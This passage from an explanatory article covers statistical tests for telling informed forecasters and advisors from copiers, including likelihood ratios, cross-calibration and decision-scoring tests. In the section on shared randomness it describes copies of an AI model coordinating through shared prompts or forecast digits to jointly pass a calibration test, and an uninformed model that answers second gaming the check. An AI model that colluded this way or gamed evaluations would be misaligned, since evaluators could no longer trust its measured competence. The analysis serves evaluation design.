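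The proof uses the inverse of the ratio, which measures B's lead over A. Suppose A correctly says the chance of rain is 80% and B says 50%. If it rains, B's lead is multiplied by 0.5/0.8 = 0.625. If it stays dry, B's lead is multiplied by 0.5/0.2 = 2.5. The average multiplier is 0.8 × 0.625 + 0.2 × 2.5 = 1. The average is also 1 when A reports any other true probability *p* and B reports any *q*, because *p*(*q*/*p*) + (1 − *p*)(1 − *q*)/(1 − *p*) = 1. So B can't make its lead grow on average, whatever it forecasts, even if it reads A's current forecast first.

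Mathematicians call a quantity that never rises on average a supermartingale. Two consequences follow:

- B's lead starts at 1, can't be negative and never rises on average, so the chance that it ever reaches 100 is at most 1 in 100. **If A is truthful, B will therefore get odds of 100 to 1 in its favour no more than 1% of the time**, even if the evaluator checks after every question and stops at the moment that suits B best.
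- If B keeps disagreeing with A, its lead almost certainly shrinks towards zero. In a typical run of five questions in the example, A's likelier outcome happens four times and the other happens once, which multiplies B's lead by 0.625⁴ × 2.5 = 0.38. Rare runs of luck keep the average at 1, while the usual result is a collapse.

### How many questions it takes

The speed of the collapse depends on how far B's forecasts are from A's. In the coin example, the logarithm of A's odds rises by an average of 0.8 ln(0.8/0.5) + 0.2 ln(0.2/0.5) = 0.193 per question. The average total reaches 4.61, the logarithm of 100-to-1 odds, after about 24 questions. Results vary by chance, so an evaluator needs about 60 questions to have a 95% chance of seeing such odds.

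A copier lasts longer. Suppose A's forecast changes between 80% and 20% on 5% of questions, and B always repeats A's last one. B is then wrong by 60 points on those questions and matches A exactly on the rest. Each disagreement adds 0.6 × ln 4 = 0.83 to the logarithm on average, but there is only one in every 20 questions, so the average reaches 4.61 after about 111 questions. (Each disagreement multiplies the odds by 4 or by ¼, so they jump from 64 to 256, and it takes about 133 questions on average before they first pass 100.)

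The table applies the same calculation to B's other moves. The rows for small gaps assume that the true probability is near 70%.

| What B reports | Average rise in the logarithm of A's odds, per question | Questions to reach 100 to 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 50% every time, while A says 80% or 20% | 0.193 | 24 |
| A's last forecast, which is 60 points out on 5% of questions | 0.042 | 111 |
| A's forecast from yesterday, typically 3 points out | 0.0021 | about 2,100 |
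| One point above A's current forecast of 70% | 0.00024 | about 19,000 |
| The half-weight mixture of A's current forecast and 50% | falls towards zero | never, because the odds can't pass 2 to 1 |
| A's current forecast | 0 | never, because the odds stay at 1 to 1 |

For any desired level of precision, Al-Najjar and Weinstein's theorem gives a number of periods that does not depend on the true probabilities, which is a stronger result than that the test works eventually. They obtain this from a 1992 result by Fudenberg and Levine, who were studying how reputations form in repeated games. Fudenberg and Levine proved that supermartingales that keep making sizeable proportional jumps all fall below any chosen level, with high probability, by a common deadline.

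If the two forecasts differ by *d* and A's is correct, the logarithm of A's odds rises by at least 2*d*² on average, whatever the true probability. A gap of 10 points therefore adds at least 0.02, so a rough deadline for reaching 100 to 1 on average is about 230 questions with gaps of that size. The questions needn't be consecutive, because those on which A and B agree leave the odds unchanged.

B can avoid the deadline only by rarely disagreeing with A. Kavaler and Smorodinsky state this alternative exactly for their own version of the test. Choose a small number ε, such as 0.05. There is then a number *K*, which depends on ε but not on the advisors or the weather, such that one of two things happens with a probability of at least 1 − ε. Either the test gives the informed advisor a rank above 1 − ε, on a scale from 0 to 1, or the two advisors' forecasts were within ε of each other in all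 but *K* periods. **B is either found out or was close to A nearly all the time.**

The theorem limits how often B can be far from A without being found out, but not how much those occasions matter. The copier that lasts 111 questions disagrees with A on only five or six of them. If those were the days when a ceasefire collapsed or a bank failed, they may have been the only days when anyone needed a forecast.

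### What a tie means

A ratio near 1 can come from two independent experts or from an expert and its copier.

The tie is harmless as long as A stays in place and either advisor may be followed. If B uses the half-weight mixture, someone who relies on B's forecasts loses almost nothing over a long contest, even though B knows nothing.

The tie does harm if somebody removes A because of it. Suppose that after 1,000 questions the odds are still below 2 to 1, and a company keeps only B because it is cheaper. B can no longer mix A's probability with its own 50%. In the coin example, its expected Brier score drops from nearly A's 0.84 to 0.75. The contest measured how B performs when it can read A, but the company now uses B when it can't. The same problem arises if the company keeps A but trusts B alone on a question that A hasn't answered.

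No other way of comparing the same forecasts and outcomes can reliably distinguish the two advisors. B's mixture gives every possible sequence of outcomes at least half the probability that A gives it. Suppose a rule would wrongly declare A the better advisor at most 1% of the time if B's forecasts were the true ones. The sequences that lead to this verdict then have a total probability of at most 1% according to B, and so at most 2% according to A. If A is right, the rule will therefore declare A better at most 2% of the time. To distinguish the advisors, the evaluator has to change what B can see or collect some other kind of evidence.

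### Why the likelihood ratio and not another comparison

An evaluator might still wonder whether some other formula would handle ordinary cases better. Kavaler and Smorodinsky approached this by listing the properties that a comparison should have and asking which tests have all of them. Their test gives A a rank equal to A's product of probabilities divided by the sum of A's and B's products, so odds of 100 to 1 become a rank of 0.99 and a perfect tie becomes 0.5. They require three properties:

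- **Anonymity.** The ranking depends only on the forecasts and outcomes, so if the advisors swap forecasts, they swap ranks.
- **Freedom from error.** An advisor with the correct probabilities must have little reason to fear that the test will strongly prefer its rival. If the test ends up ranking A below 1%, the outcomes that led to this must have been at least 99 times as likely according to B as according to A.
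- **Reasonableness.** If B considers some set of outcomes much more likely than A does, B must see some chance that those outcomes would earn it a correspondingly high rank.

A test that always declares a tie is anonymous and never makes an error, but it isn't reasonable. Kavaler and Smorodinsky prove that their test has all three properties and is essentially the only one that does. Any other anonymous and reasonable test either makes errors for some pair of advisors or settles on the same ranking in the long run, though it may get there differently, for example more slowly. Because the result covers only the long-run ranking, an evaluator can't use it to decide where to set the threshold in a contest of 200 questions.

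Al-Najjar and Weinstein's original test isn't error-free in this sense, because it favours whoever is ahead, however small the lead. Suppose A correctly gives a 99% chance of rain on the first day, B says 100%, and they give identical forecasts from then on. If it rains that first day, as it will 99% of the time, B stays ahead for good and the test picks the wrong advisor. Kavaler and Smorodinsky's version gives B a rank of 0.5025, barely above the 0.5 of a tie. A copier could exploit the original test by matching A everywhere except on one nearly certain event. An evaluator should therefore publish the odds instead of just the winner, and treat anything short of a threshold such as 100 to 1 as a tie.

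Some ties are unavoidable under any error-free test. An earlier paper, *On comparison of expert* (Kavaler and Smorodinsky, 2017), studies a test that names one advisor or declares a tie after infinitely many forecasts. It shows that a test can be certain to name the informed advisor only if the two sets of forecasts are incompatible in the long run, meaning that one advisor considers some pattern of outcomes certain and the other considers it impossible. An advisor that always gives a 60% chance of rain and one that always gives 70% meet this condition, since the long-run share of rainy days can't be both, but an advisor and its close copier don't.

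### When neither advisor is informed

So far, A has known the true probabilities. The ratio can still clearly favor one advisor when neither knows them. In the earlier fair-coin example, the advisor that always says 60% gains 0.49 per day on the one that always says 10%, and should lead by 100 to 1 in about ten days, even though both are wrong.

No comparison of this kind can guarantee that the evaluator will notice when both advisors are ignorant. Sandroni and Olszewski (2009), in *Manipulability of Comparative Tests*, prove that two uninformed advisors, acting independently, can both pass a comparative test even if the tester has unlimited data. This is compatible with Al-Najjar and Weinstein's positive result about identifying which of two advisors is informed, because that result assumes one of them is, as Barreras and Riascos (2019) point out in *Screening of Informed and Uninformed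 Experts*.

The coin example fits both results. If A can see the coin and B always says 50%, A pulls clearly ahead within a few dozen questions. If neither advisor can see it and both say 50%, the odds never move from 1 to 1, and 50% is the correct probability given what anyone in the contest can observe. A test that failed these two advisors would also fail two truthful ones if rain really were random. Feinberg and Stewart (2008) describe a test, related to cross-calibration, that two ignorant advisors can't both manipulate, but it fails some truthful advisors.

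An evaluator who doubts both advisors can add a third set of forecasts, such as their own. *Nonmanipulable Bayesian Testing* (Stewart, 2009) shows that a likelihood test based on the tester's own beliefs, updated as outcomes arrive, can distinguish informed from uninformed advisors with high probability according to those beliefs. The test wrongly rejects informed advisors when the tester quickly learns the true probabilities without help, because an advisor can't show its knowledge by outpredicting someone who already has it.

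A simple baseline, such as always saying 50%, can serve a similar purpose, but it doesn't expose a copier. When A leads the baseline by 100 to 1, an advisor using the half-weight mixture leads it by at least 50 to 1. Both advisors have clearly beaten the baseline, so the evaluator knows that at least one of them has information, but not which one.

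## Checking calibration where the advisors disagree

The likelihood ratio ranks the advisors with a single number, but it doesn't show which of the loser's forecasts were wrong, and it can't fail both advisors. An evaluator who needs this information can check calibration separately for each combination of the advisors' forecasts. Feinberg and Stewart (2008) introduced this procedure, the cross-calibration test, in *Testing Multiple Forecasters*.

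In their example, one advisor puts the chance of a rise in unemployment at 40% for the same periods where another puts it at 30%. Unemployment can't rise in both 40% and 30% of those periods, so with enough of them, the record will show that at least one advisor is wrong.

### How to run the test

1. Divide the probabilities from 0% to 100% into *n* equal intervals, with *n* at least five.
2. For each question, note which interval each advisor's forecast falls into. Each pair of intervals is a cell, so two advisors produce *n*² cells.
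3. In each cell, calculate the share of questions on which the event happened.
4. Pass an advisor if, in every cell, this share lies within the interval that the advisor named.

Take the cell in which A names interval number *i* and B names interval number *j*, and let *f* be the share of its questions on which the event happened. A passes in this cell if

|*f* − (2*i* − 1)/(2*n*)| ≤ 1/(2*n*).

The fraction (2*i* − 1)/(2*n*) is the middle of A's interval, and 1/(2*n*) is half its width. B's condition is the same with *j* in place of *i*. Feinberg and Stewart apply the rule to an infinite sequence of questions, and only to cells that receive infinitely many of them.

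The advisors name their intervals simultaneously and can see only each other's past forecasts.

Suppose A correctly says 20% on half of 1,000 questions and 80% on the other half, while B always says 50%. The theorems allow intervals with other starting points, so the examples here use ten-point intervals centred on round numbers, such as 15–25% and 45–55%.

| A's forecast | B's forecast | Questions | Events expected | Share |
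|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 50% | 500 | 100 | 20% |
| 80% | 50% | 500 | 400 | 80% |

B is perfectly calibrated when checked on its own, because 500 of the 1,000 events happen, but it is miscalibrated in both joint cells. If 50% were the right forecast for the 500 questions in a cell, about 250 events would happen, give or take 11. The actual counts are 100 and 400.

Both advisors can also fail the test. In the earlier fair-coin example, rain falls on half the days, so neither the advisor that always says 60% nor the one that always says 10% passes.

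### Exposing a delayed copier

The copier from the likelihood-ratio example repeats A's previous forecast, and A switches between 20% and 80% on 5% of questions. The copier's expected record over 1,000 questions is as follows.

| A's forecast | B's forecast | Questions | Events expected | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 20% | 475 | 95 | 20% |
| 80% | 80% | 475 | 380 | 80% |
| 20% | 80% | 25 | 5 | 20% |
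| 80% | 20% | 25 | 20 | 80% |

An ordinary calibration check would not detect B's copying. When B gives a probability of 80%, the event happens 77% of the time, and when B gives 20%, it happens 23% of the time. Both frequencies are within B's ten-point intervals.

The 25 questions on which A said 20% and B said 80% are enough to show that B is miscalibrated there. B's forecasts imply about 20 events and A's imply 5, while the count typically varies by about two through chance. If A's 20% is right, the probability that more than half of these events happen is below one in a thousand.

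With only 100 questions, each disagreement cell contains two or three questions. The share can then only be 0%, 33%, 50%, 67% or 100%. None of these lies in either advisor's interval, so applying the rule literally would fail A as well. The likelihood-ratio test, which needs about 111 questions, does better on short records because it combines the evidence from both cells and doesn't require a stable frequency in either.

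If B can read A's current forecast and repeat it, the cells where the two disagree stay empty, and B passes whenever A does. The same happens if B says 71% when A says 70%, because both numbers fall in the same interval.

### Why an informed advisor passes

Feinberg and Stewart prove that an advisor reporting the true probabilities passes with probability 1, whatever the other advisors do. On each question, the outcome differs from the true probability by an amount that nobody can predict and that averages zero. B's forecast helps decide which cell a question goes into, but B must choose it before the outcome is known, so B can't collect A's unlucky questions in one cell. The differences therefore average out in every cell that keeps receiving questions.

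"Informed" is a demanding condition here, because A must know everything relevant that B knows. Suppose it rains on half of all days, and A and B each see a different clue that is right 70% of the time, with independent errors. Each honestly reports 70% or 30%, and each is calibrated on its own. But when both say 70%, it rains on 84% of those days, since 0.49/(0.49 + 0.09) = 0.84. When they disagree, it rains on 50%. Both advisors are therefore miscalibrated in every cell.

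Strähl and Ziegel (2015) state this requirement explicitly in *Cross-calibration of probabilistic forecasts*, where a cross-calibrated forecaster has to make the best use of its competitors' information as well as its own. Neither advisor in the two-clue example could do so, because their answers were sealed. Two honest experts with different information can both fail, so an evaluator shouldn't treat a failure as proof of ignorance. A joint pass doesn't prove that both advisors know something either, because an expert and its instant copier pass together.

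After a joint failure, the evaluator can improve the expected Brier score from 0.79 to 0.82 by replacing the two forecasts with the share observed in each cell (84%, 50% or 16%). If B is a copier and A is correct, this replacement doesn't improve the score, because A's forecast already matches the share in every cell.

### What "nearly always fails" means

When an uninformed B is tested alongside an informed A, B fails with certainty unless the true distribution belongs to a "category one" set. A distribution here is a rule that gives the probability of rain on every future day after every possible history.

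There are finitely many cells, so if B's interval is separated from A's infinitely often, some cell of disagreement keeps receiving entries forever. That cell's share can't lie in both intervals, and since A passes, B fails. To have any chance of passing, B must therefore reach a point after which it is likely to stay close to A for good.

B can follow few distributions. Any distribution that B can follow can be altered so that it stays the same for the next thousand days, after which whichever outcome was less likely under the original becomes certain. B gets no warning of the change during those thousand days, and the proof uses this to show that a strategy that stays close to the original distribution won't stay close to the altered one. The same construction works if the change comes after a million days.

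Roughly, a set of distributions is nowhere dense if data from a finite period can never rule out every distribution outside it. A category one set is a union of countably many nowhere dense sets. Here, those sets come from the possible finite histories after which B might settle close to A. However long the evaluator has been watching, the data can't rule out every distribution under which B fails.

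This is weaker than saying that B will probably fail. Feinberg and Stewart show that, for any fixed forecasting rule, the outcome sequences on which it is calibrated form a category one set, even though such a sequence is certain to occur if the rule is correct. For example, the sequences in which heads come up about half the time are "small" in this sense, yet a fair coin produces one of them with probability 1. They use category because there is no uniform way to spread probability over all possible distributions, so nobody can say what percentage of them B would pass.

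The theorem therefore doesn't give an evaluator a failure rate for a real contest. If A's forecasts stop changing after some date, the delayed copier agrees with A from then on and passes. This may be rare among all conceivable distributions, but it may well happen with the questions in a real contest.

### When both advisors are guessing

Feinberg and Stewart use a strict version of the test when no informed advisor is present. In the ordinary version, neighbouring intervals both include the boundary between them, so a share of exactly 20% satisfies both an advisor that named 0–20% and one that named 20–40%. The strict version assigns each boundary to only one interval. Two advisors can then both pass only if they name the same interval on all but finitely many questions.

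Uninformed advisors find this difficult because they need randomness to pass an ordinary calibration test, as in Foster and Vohra's strategy. Suppose each of them picks between two neighbouring intervals by tossing its own coin. They agree on about half the questions, and have about a one in a thousand chance of agreeing on ten in a row. To agree forever, they must eventually stop randomising and follow a predictable path. That path is a fixed rule, which is calibrated only on a category one set of outcome sequences. Feinberg and Stewart conclude that, outside such a set, two uninformed advisors have no chance of both passing.

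One uninformed advisor may still pass. If the other advisors' strategies are fixed and B knows them, B has a randomised strategy that passes on every sequence of outcomes. With five uninformed advisors, the theorem therefore guarantees that at least four fail for most true distributions, but not that all five do.

The strict test can also fail an informed advisor. Suppose the true probability is always slightly below 20% and creeps up towards it. A correctly names the interval below 20%, but the share of events converges to exactly 20%, which belongs to the next interval. *Mostly Calibrated* (Feinberg and Lambert, 2011) presents a calibration-based test of a single advisor that can't be manipulated, but it also fails informed advisors on a category one set of distributions.

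### Shared randomness

The result for two uninformed advisors assumes that they randomize independently. If they can share random numbers, both can run the same calibration strategy and always name the same interval. The cells where they disagree then stay empty, so the test has no more power than it would against one advisor.

Copies of the same AI model could easily violate this assumption. With random sampling switched off, two copies that receive the same prompt will usually give the same answer. Even with sampling on, each could base its "random" choice on something both can see, such as the wording of the question. Sealing answers doesn't prevent this, because neither copy needs to read the other's answer. An evaluator who wants two independent tests of ignorance should use advisors from different developers, although even these may have learned similar habits from similar training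 data.

Rounding forecasts into intervals also helps protect the test from manipulation. According to the working-paper version of *Testing Multiple Forecasters*, uninformed advisors can jointly manipulate tests that let them report precise probabilities. The extra digits could help them coordinate. If yesterday's forecasts were 61.3482% and 58.9017%, both advisors can use the last digits as shared random numbers today.

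Seeing the rival's current forecast has an even stronger effect. *Tractable Agreement Protocols* (Collina, Goel and colleagues, 2024) studies a person and an AI model that take turns revising their forecasts of the same event. A party is "conversation-calibrated" if its forecasts are calibrated for each value of the other's most recent forecast. The paper also gives an efficient procedure that turns any model into one that approximately meets this condition, whoever it is talking to.

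They aim to help the two parties agree and become more accurate. However, "any model" includes an uninformed one. If B is uninformed but answers second, it can keep a separate calibration record for each interval that A might name, and use the relevant record to choose its forecast. B then passes its side of the check without any information of its own. The test therefore works only if A and B announce their forecasts simultaneously, as in Feinberg and Stewart's model.

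### Too many cells and too few questions

Even when every assumption holds, the literal test can require a very large number of questions. Strähl and Ziegel simulated it with five intervals, and therefore 25 cells. One forecaster knew the true probability, which was the average of two random numbers, while the other saw only one of those numbers. They ran the simulation 1,000 times for each contest length and counted how often the informed forecaster passed.

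| Questions | Informed forecaster passes |
|---|---|
| 10,000 | 11% |
| 100,000 | 33% |
| 1 million | 85% |
| 5 million | 99% |

The informed forecaster fails the check because some cells contain few questions. In a cell with four questions, the share of events that occur can easily fall outside the right interval by chance, and one such cell is enough to fail. Strähl and Ziegel therefore derive statistical tests of cross-calibration. They also extend the idea from yes-or-no events to quantities such as inflation.

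A simpler repair is to fail an advisor only when the share is further outside its interval than chance would explain. Checking more cells makes a false alarm more likely, so the margin has to grow. To keep the overall chance of a false alarm at 5%, the margin should be about three standard errors for 25 cells and about five for 100,000.

Getting enough questions into each cell is a much bigger problem than widening the margin. With 10 intervals and five advisors, there are 10⁵ = 100,000 combinations of forecasts. Putting 25 questions in each would take 2.5 million questions, even if they were spread evenly.

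Comparing the advisors in pairs reduces this number. Five advisors form ten pairs with 100 cells each, and every question counts towards all ten pairs, so 2,500 evenly spread questions would put 25 in each cell. Collina and colleagues also use pairwise conditions when they extend their protocol to more than two parties, to avoid a requirement that grows exponentially with the number of parties. It is enough to check one party against all the others, and each of the others against that party.

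Pairwise checks can miss errors that only show up in a three-way comparison. Suppose the event happens 80% of the time when B and C give the same forecast and 20% of the time when they differ, and that agreement and disagreement are equally common whatever B or C forecasts. An advisor A that always forecasts 50% then looks calibrated against B alone and against C alone. Grouping the cases by both B's and C's forecasts shows that A is 30 percentage points too low when they agree and 30 points too high when they differ.

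### Small gaps, rare failures and deadlines

Wide intervals fill up faster but hide larger errors. If the true probability is 60% and two intervals meet there, an advisor that says 69% and one that says 60% both pass the ordinary test, because the share of events that happen falls on the boundary between the intervals.

Smaller errors can be detected with narrower intervals, but only over many questions. The copier that submits yesterday's forecast is typically 3 points away from A. With ten-point intervals and forecasts spread evenly, it names the same interval as A on about three-quarters of questions and usually a neighbouring one on the rest. In a cell where the two intervals are neighbours, the share of events is only about 2 points to A's side of the boundary between them. Detecting that difference at two standard errors takes roughly 2,500 questions in that cell, or about 200,000 in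 the whole contest, compared with about 2,100 for the likelihood-ratio test.

The test also ignores any disagreement that doesn't recur. Kavaler and Smorodinsky (2017) use cross-calibration to compare two advisors, favouring one if it passes and the other fails. They show that this comparison never wrongly favours the uninformed advisor, but can fail to pick a winner even when the answer is obvious. In their example, A is certain that the first day will be dry, B is certain that it will be wet, and both correctly predict rain every day after that. The first day is dry, so B gave zero probability to something that happened. Both still pass, because they disagreed only once.

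Feinberg and Stewart note that an advisor bound to fail will, with high probability, do so in finite time, but that there may be no common limit on how long this takes, whereas the likelihood-ratio test has a deadline.

For large disagreements, an evaluator can add a crude limit to cross-calibration. The evaluator uses five intervals for each advisor's forecasts, which gives 25 cells, and checks each cell once, when it receives its hundredth question. An advisor fails if the share of events in a cell is 20 points or more away from its average forecast there. By Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound on the effect of luck, the chance that a truthful A fails in a given cell is at most 2*e*⁻⁸, or 0.07%, even if B adapts its forecasts to the past record. The chance that a truthful A fails in any of the 25 cells is below 2%.

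If B's interval is three or more steps away from A's, their forecasts differ by at least 40 points, so B must fail if A passes. Only six cells have a gap this large, so B will be caught before it makes 600 such forecasts. The likelihood-ratio test would usually need only about 15 to catch B, so this limit is useful mainly to an evaluator who also wants to know which forecasts were wrong.

### Pooling the disagreements

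*Reconciling Individual Probability Forecasts* (Roth, Tolbert and Weinstein, 2022) avoids most of the cells by setting aside the questions on which two models nearly agree and sorting the rest into two groups, those where A's forecast is higher and those where B's is. If every remaining gap exceeds 10 points, the models' average forecasts in each group also differ by more than 10 points. The share of events that actually occur in each group must then be more than 5 points away from at least one of that group's two averages.

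Pooling greatly reduces the number of questions needed to test the day-old copier. If the evaluator keeps only questions where the two forecasts differ by more than 3 points, B is above A on about 16% of all questions and below A on another 16%. B's average error in each group is about 4.6 points. For probabilities near 70%, detecting this error at two standard errors takes about 400 questions in a group, or 2,500 in all, compared with 200,000 for a single cell. When A is right, all of B's errors within a group have the same sign, so they can't cancel as they do in an ordinary calibration test.

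Roth and colleagues then correct whichever model is wrong by shifting its forecasts in the group to match the observed share. This always improves the model's Brier score, by the fraction of all questions that are in the group times the square of the shift. Repeating the process produces two models that nearly agree. Ignoring constants and logarithms, making them agree to within ε on all but a fraction α of cases takes about 1/(α³ε²) examples. A version that achieves cross-calibration by updating every cell separately takes about 1/(αε⁴), so it needs fewer examples when α is smaller than ε and more when α is larger.

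These finite-sample results assume that the two models are fixed in advance and that the data are fresh, independent draws from one population. An advisor that changes its forecasts after watching its rival violates those assumptions. The evaluator can still use the two groups to check such an advisor, because a truthful A's errors average out in any group whose membership is fixed before the outcomes are known.

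Multicalibration broadens this idea by requiring a forecaster to be calibrated within every group on a chosen list, such as patients over 65 or days with high humidity. If each group consists of the questions on which A named a particular interval, multicalibration of B amounts to cross-calibration with A. *The Sample Complexity of Multicalibration* (2026) proves that building a forecaster with an average error of at most ε in every group takes about 1/ε³ examples, ignoring logarithms, when the list of groups may grow as ε shrinks. For a fixed list, about 1/ε² is enough, as with ordinary calibration. *Sample Complexity of Multicalibration for Multilevel Properties* (2026) finds that some targets more complicated than an average require 1/ε⁴ or 1/ε⁵ examples.

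These figures are for the data a developer needs to build a multicalibrated forecaster, and an evaluator needs a different amount to test one. The average error is also a poor measure for catching copiers, because it weights each mistake by how often it occurs. The copier that is 60 points out on 5% of questions has an average error of only 0.025 × 0.6 = 0.015 in each of A's two groups. A developer aiming for an error of 0.02 would accept it, although 25 questions from either cell of disagreement would show that its forecasts there are badly wrong.

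## Deciding who answers first when only the chosen advice is tried

So far, both advisors have given probabilities, which the evaluator could check against the same outcome. When they recommend actions instead, as in the earlier example of repairing or replacing a failing server, the evaluator sees only what happened after the action someone took.

In *Testing Decision Makers without Counterfactuals*, Babichenko (2026) asks whether an evaluator can still find out which of two agents, a decision-maker and an advisor, knows more. In each round, the decision-maker picks one of *n* options and the advisor recommends one. The evaluator sees the decision, the advice and the result of the decision, a number between 1 and *K* (higher is better). Babichenko's main example is a government and its opposition. A company that uses one AI agent and is considering switching to a rival has the same problem.

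The model makes two strong assumptions. The first is that one agent knows everything the other knows, plus something that would improve its best choice by at least a fixed amount on average in every round. The second is that both agents care only about being selected at the end.

### Why honest choices don't settle it

Suppose first that both agents ignore the contest and choose whatever looks best. In an example from Babichenko, a safe option always pays 2 and a risky one pays either 1 or 3, so the risky option is better if its chance of paying 3 is above 50%. Each round is one of three equally common kinds.

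| Decision | Advice | Result on record | Chance that risky pays 3, if the advisor knows more | Chance that risky pays 3, if the decision-maker knows more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe | Safe | 2 | 0% | 40% |
| Safe | Risky | 2 | 80% | 40% |
| Risky | Risky | 3 in 80% of rounds, otherwise 1 | 80% | 80% |

The last two columns show two worlds that produce the same record. In the first, the decision-maker should have taken the advice in the middle row, which would have yielded 2.6 on average. In the second, that advice would have yielded only 1.8. The evaluator can't work out which world this is from any amount of data, because nobody tries the risky option in those rounds.

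In *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2025) analysed 1,891 cases in Dane County, Wisconsin, where a judge either required cash bail or released the arrested person without a deposit. An algorithm made a recommendation in every case, but the judge saw it only in a random selection. When the judge required bail, the researchers could not observe what the person would have done if released without it. They could therefore calculate only upper and lower limits on the difference in performance between the algorithm and the judge. These limits tend to be closer together when the two agree more often. In this study, they were still close enough to show that the algorithm alone would have done worse than the judge, mainly by requiring bail unnecessarily.

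### A test for simultaneous choices

A scoring test assigns each combination of decision, advice and result a number that stays the same in every round. It selects the decision-maker if the average is above zero and the advisor if it is below zero. The evaluator decides in advance who wins a tie.

Babichenko proves that one such test works if both agents choose at the same time. If the result is *u*, the score is

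- *u* if the decision and the advice match, and
- −*u*/(*n* − 1) if they differ.

Ties go to the decision-maker, who therefore wants to match the advice, while the advisor wants to avoid a match. Dividing by *n* − 1 compensates for matches being harder when there are many options. An advisor that recommends at random matches once in *n* rounds, so the average is exactly zero whatever the decision-maker does. The advisor wins only if the average is below zero.

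A decision-maker that knows at least as much as the advisor can prevent this by choosing each option with a probability inversely proportional to its expected result. If repairing the server is worth 3 and replacing it is worth 1, it repairs 25% of the time. When the advice is to repair, the expected score is 0.25 × 3 − 0.75 × 1 = 0. When the advice is to replace, the signs reverse and the expected score is again zero. The advisor can't do better than a tie, so it loses.

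Suppose that repairing is worth 3 and replacing 1 on half the days, and the values are swapped on the rest. Only the advisor knows which kind of day it is. The decision-maker would need to repair 25% of the time on the first kind of day and 75% on the second, but it can't tell them apart. The advisor can exploit this by always recommending the worse option. Whatever the decision-maker picks, it is the better option half the time, so the choices differ and the score is −3. The other half of the time, the choices match and the score is +1. The average score is −1, so the advisor wins.

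For a contest of *T* rounds, Babichenko selects the decision-maker if the total score is at least −*T*^(3/4). When *T* is large, this margin is much larger than the effect of luck on the total, which is proportional to √*T*, and much smaller than the drop caused by a better-informed advisor, which is proportional to *T*.

The paper bounds the chance of selecting the wrong agent by exp(−√*T*), which omits the dependence on *K*, the limit on the size of the scores. The proof has exp(−√*T*/(2*K*)), but Hoeffding's inequality for scores between −*K* and *K* gives exp(−√*T*/(2*K*²)). If the advisor is the better-informed agent and can lower the average by δ per round, the proof also requires at least 16/δ⁴ rounds.

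In the server example, *K* is 3 and δ is 1. The corrected bound guarantees an error below 5% after about 2,900 rounds, although a normal approximation suggests 70 are enough. Small advantages take far longer to detect. With δ = 0.1, the proof requires 160,000 rounds, and the advisor's expected total doesn't reach the threshold until round 10,000.

### What it costs to find the better agent

The matching test identifies the better-informed agent, but it gives both agents reasons to choose badly. In Babichenko's example, two options always yield *K* and 1, and both agents know this. The decision-maker's scores are as follows.

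| | Advice: option 1 | Advice: option 2 |
|---|---|---|
| **Decision: option 1 (pays *K*)** | *K* | −*K* |
| **Decision: option 2 (pays 1)** | −1 | 1 |

Let *q* be the probability that the decision-maker takes option 1. Its expected score is *qK* − (1 − *q*) against one recommendation and the negative of that against the other. It can avoid a loss only if both scores are zero, so *q* = 1/(*K* + 1). If the better option yields 9, the decision-maker takes it only 10% of the time, and the average result is 1.8. The average stays below 2 for any *K*.

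A different scoring test could reduce the damage, but not by much. Babichenko proves that with two options and simultaneous choices, no scoring test can both identify the better-informed agent and guarantee more than half of what the decision-maker could achieve by choosing well, and tossing a coin already guarantees half.

The proof uses a safe option that pays a large number *k* and a risky one that pays 1 or *k*³. If the risky option can't pay *k*³, the decision-maker should choose the safe one. If it has a 1/*k* chance of paying *k*³, its expected payoff is about *k*², so the decision-maker should choose it. Any test that works requires the decision-maker to randomise, and its odds of choosing each option can change only slightly between the two cases because the chance of *k*³ differs by only 1/*k*. A decision-maker that usually chooses correctly in one case therefore usually chooses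 wrongly in the other.

The conflict arises partly because the contest is zero-sum, so one agent's gain is the other's loss. In *Decision Scoring Rules*, Oesterheld and Conitzer study how to pay experts for recommendations that somebody then follows. They find that good advice requires giving the expert a share in the result, and that with several experts, none should be able to profit if the project goes poorly. The matching test breaks this rule whenever the choices differ, because the decision-maker then loses more points the better the result is. Any zero-sum score that rewards one agent for a good result has the same problem, since the other agent gains from a bad one.

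*Anti-herding and strategic consultation* (Levy, 2004) found a related problem among decision-makers who care about their reputation. They contradict other people's recommendations too often, and some avoid consulting advisors even when advice is free. Advisors who foresee this behavior skew their recommendations, even if they care only about the outcome.

### When one side sees the other's choice

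The matching test fails if either agent can see the other's choice first, because that agent can then win every time without knowing anything about the options. A decision-maker can match the advice it hears, and an advisor can recommend something other than the decision it sees.

Babichenko proves that no other scoring test solves this problem, whichever agent goes first, even with only two options and the same situation in every round.

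1. When both agents know the same things, a working test must produce an average of exactly zero. If one agent could win with equal knowledge, it could still win after its rival learned something that matters only once in a million rounds, and the test would then select the wrong agent.
2. The second mover can therefore hold the average at zero without knowing anything. If it couldn't do so against the worst possible mixture of results, the first mover would win when both agents knew that mixture, which step 1 rules out.
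3. Ties must therefore go to the first mover, since otherwise an ignorant second mover would win. A better-informed second mover has to push the average below zero.
4. Each opening choice must protect the first mover from a negative average only when one particular option is better. If the same choice protected it in both cases, an ignorant first mover could always make that choice and win the tie.
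5. The scores would therefore have to change sign exactly where the two options become equally good. But that point depends on the results of both options, and each score can use only one of them.

The missing result matters in step 5. Suppose repairing the server works half the time. Repairing is better than replacing if replacing works 40% of the time and worse if replacing works 60% of the time, but the repair results look the same either way.

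In the simultaneous test, the advisor's knowledge helps because the decision-maker must commit to a choice before seeing the advice. An organiser using this test must therefore keep both choices hidden until both have been made. A fixed speaking order, as in a debate, removes this protection.

### One safe option and one risky one

There is an exception if one option's result is known in advance. For example, a manager deciding whether to accept a risky project may know exactly what will happen if they reject it. Observing the other option's result is then enough to compare the two, and a scoring test can work if the advisor answers first.

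Let *c* be the safe payoff and *u* the payoff from the risky option. The score is zero if the decision-maker plays safe. If it takes the risk, the score is *u* − *c* when the advice was to play safe and *c* − *u* when the advice was to take the risk. The score measures how much the advisor should regret its advice. Ties go to the advisor.

A better-informed advisor wins by always recommending the better option, since the decision-maker then can't expect a positive score from taking the risk. The decision-maker doesn't gain by copying either. Its expected score is negative if it follows good advice to take the risk, and it only ties if it follows advice to play safe.

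A better-informed decision-maker wins by taking the risk whenever it knows the advice is wrong.

| Advice | Better option | Decision-maker's best reply | Expected score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe | Safe | Safe | 0 |
| Safe | Risky | Risky | Positive |
| Risky | Safe | Risky | Positive |
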